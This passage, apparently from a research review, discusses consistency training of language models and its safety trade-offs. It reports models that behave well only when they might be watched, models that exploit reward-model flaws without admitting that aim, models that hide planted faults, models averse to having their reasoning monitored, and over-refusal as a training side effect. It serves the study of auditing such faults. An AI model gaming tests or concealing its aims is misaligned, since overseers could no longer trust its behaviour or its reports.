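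The training did not make the models more resistant to change in general. Resistance to losing anything outside the "self" fell more often than it rose. Models that identified with their weights also became more willing to accept a shutdown if an identical copy would continue the work (74%, versus 47% for untrained models). The effect on oversight may therefore depend on what a model identifies with. These were choices in written scenarios, so they don't show what a model would do if it had the means to resist.

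A related experiment, *Consciousness Cluster*, trained models to claim that they are conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that these models developed an aversion to having their reasoning monitored but remained cooperative on practical tasks. Neither experiment used consistency training.

A stable persona could also make a model safer. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) lists training for self-consistency among the pressures that make models more coherent, and cites evidence that a model complies more readily with harmful requests as it drifts further from its usual persona.

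Pres and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that models which reliably describe their own behaviour are easier to audit. A model trained to explain itself faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. They add that deception becomes harder to keep up as the training covers more situations.

The best evidence for the first part of this reply comes from a different method. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe what it has learned. They tested the add-on on 56 other models with hidden faults, all trained not to disclose them. An auditing agent identified the fault 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

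That gain is real but modest, and two further results show its limits. One test model had learned to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, a system that scores responses during training. With the add-on, it admitted 16 of 52 such behaviours, up from 2, but never its underlying aim of getting high scores. The add-on also worked less well on faults that were already in the model when its training began. For two such faults, the share of answers that revealed them fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A developer worried about a flaw in its own base model is in this second situation.

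The reply is weakest in the case where the objection matters most, a model that behaves well only when it might be watched. Self-consistency training rewards a model when its description of itself matches the behaviour the trainer can observe. A model that says it refuses dangerous requests therefore earns the full reward if it refuses them whenever someone might be watching, even if it complies at other times. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency at this level doesn't guarantee honesty, and they recommend continuing to test for deception and for awareness of being tested. They also advise against relying on people to judge explanations, since a false explanation can still persuade people if it is plausible.

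### Correct some faults first and test again afterwards

Africa and Mani recommend that developers reduce coherent faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, search for new faults afterwards, and not treat sampling more answers as a safeguard.

The advice about order is sensible, but no experiment has compared the two orders on the same model. The closest evidence is that several consistency methods strongly increased sycophancy in a base Llama model but not in its instruction-tuned version, and the two models differ in more than sycophancy. For BCT, the advice also sounds circular, because developers mainly use BCT to reduce sycophancy. It makes more sense as advice about the model's answers to clean prompts. If those answers are already flattering or wrong, another kind of training has to fix them first.

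The second objective that Pres and colleagues propose might do this in the same training run if it uses correct answers. A term that only keeps the model close to a sycophantic reference copy would not help. Africa and Mani did not test whether either version would have prevented the increase they saw.

Their advice about sampling has firmer support. When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes it more certain that the majority will be wrong. Their advice to test models after training is even easier to accept, because almost every run in their experiments changed the models' scores on harmful requests, which none of the training targeted. They also recommend testing models of the size developers intend to deploy, because the largest models sometimes reacted differently from the small ones.

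### A second copy as a warning

Imran and colleagues are cautious about making consistency a general training goal because of consistency training gaming, where a model is consistent only on prompts that resemble its training. They would leave the deployed model unchanged and train a copy to behave the same way whether or not a prompt looks like a test. They would then compare the two models on safety tests. A difference in their behaviour may mean that the original was responding to signs of a test.

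In this made-up example, the figures show how often each model takes a forbidden shortcut. The developer sees only the two columns for tests.

| Situation | Original on tests (%) | Original in real use (%) | Copy on tests (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original behaves better on tests, and the copy has lost this habit | 5 | 20 | 20 | Correct warning |
| The original behaves the same everywhere, but training made the copy worse | 5 | 5 | 20 | False alarm |
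| The original behaves better on tests, and so does the copy | 5 | 20 | 5 | Missed |
| The original behaves badly everywhere | 20 | 20 | 20 | No warning |

The first two rows look identical to the developer. A control copy given the same amount of training but no consistency reward would help to tell them apart. If the control also takes shortcuts in 20% of tests, the extra training is probably the cause. The third row shows why the lack of a gap is not reassuring. In the last row, the comparison works as intended because the model doesn't treat tests differently, and the ordinary test result already reveals the problem.

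Small differences are also hard to detect. A developer would need about 500 tasks per model just for the difference between a rate of 5% and one of 8% to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Imran and colleagues have not yet tried the comparison on a model that games its tests.

Training only a separate copy of the model protects users from the training's side effects, such as over-refusal, but users also miss its benefits. If a developer used BCT against sycophancy but trained only a copy, users would still get the more sycophantic model. The case for a separate copy is strongest when the aim is to stop a model from behaving differently under test, because success is then hardest to verify. It is weaker when the aim is to stop a model from being swayed by a user's mistaken suggestion, because a developer can measure that effect directly with an answer key.

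### Do developers already use it?

A limited search of developers' 2026 papers and system cards (the reports that accompany new models) found no developer that reported training a released model with BCT, ACT, OPCT or RMCT. Irpan and colleagues argued that BCT could simplify training, but their work on Gemini 2.5 Flash was a research experiment.

This is only weak evidence that developers don't use these methods, because system cards describe a model's behaviour in far more detail than its training. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but is discouraging or dismissive slightly more often. Many kinds of training could produce that pattern.

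Consistency training in a looser sense is common. Africa and Mani use the term for any method that takes a model's own outputs, confidence or judgements as the training signal. Their examples include the Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 models, whose developers sampled several answers and trained on selected ones, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own responses. This definition is very broad, since a separate reward model or an answer key may select the answers. But if these methods do belong together, the advice to test for new faults after training also applies to developers who have never used BCT.
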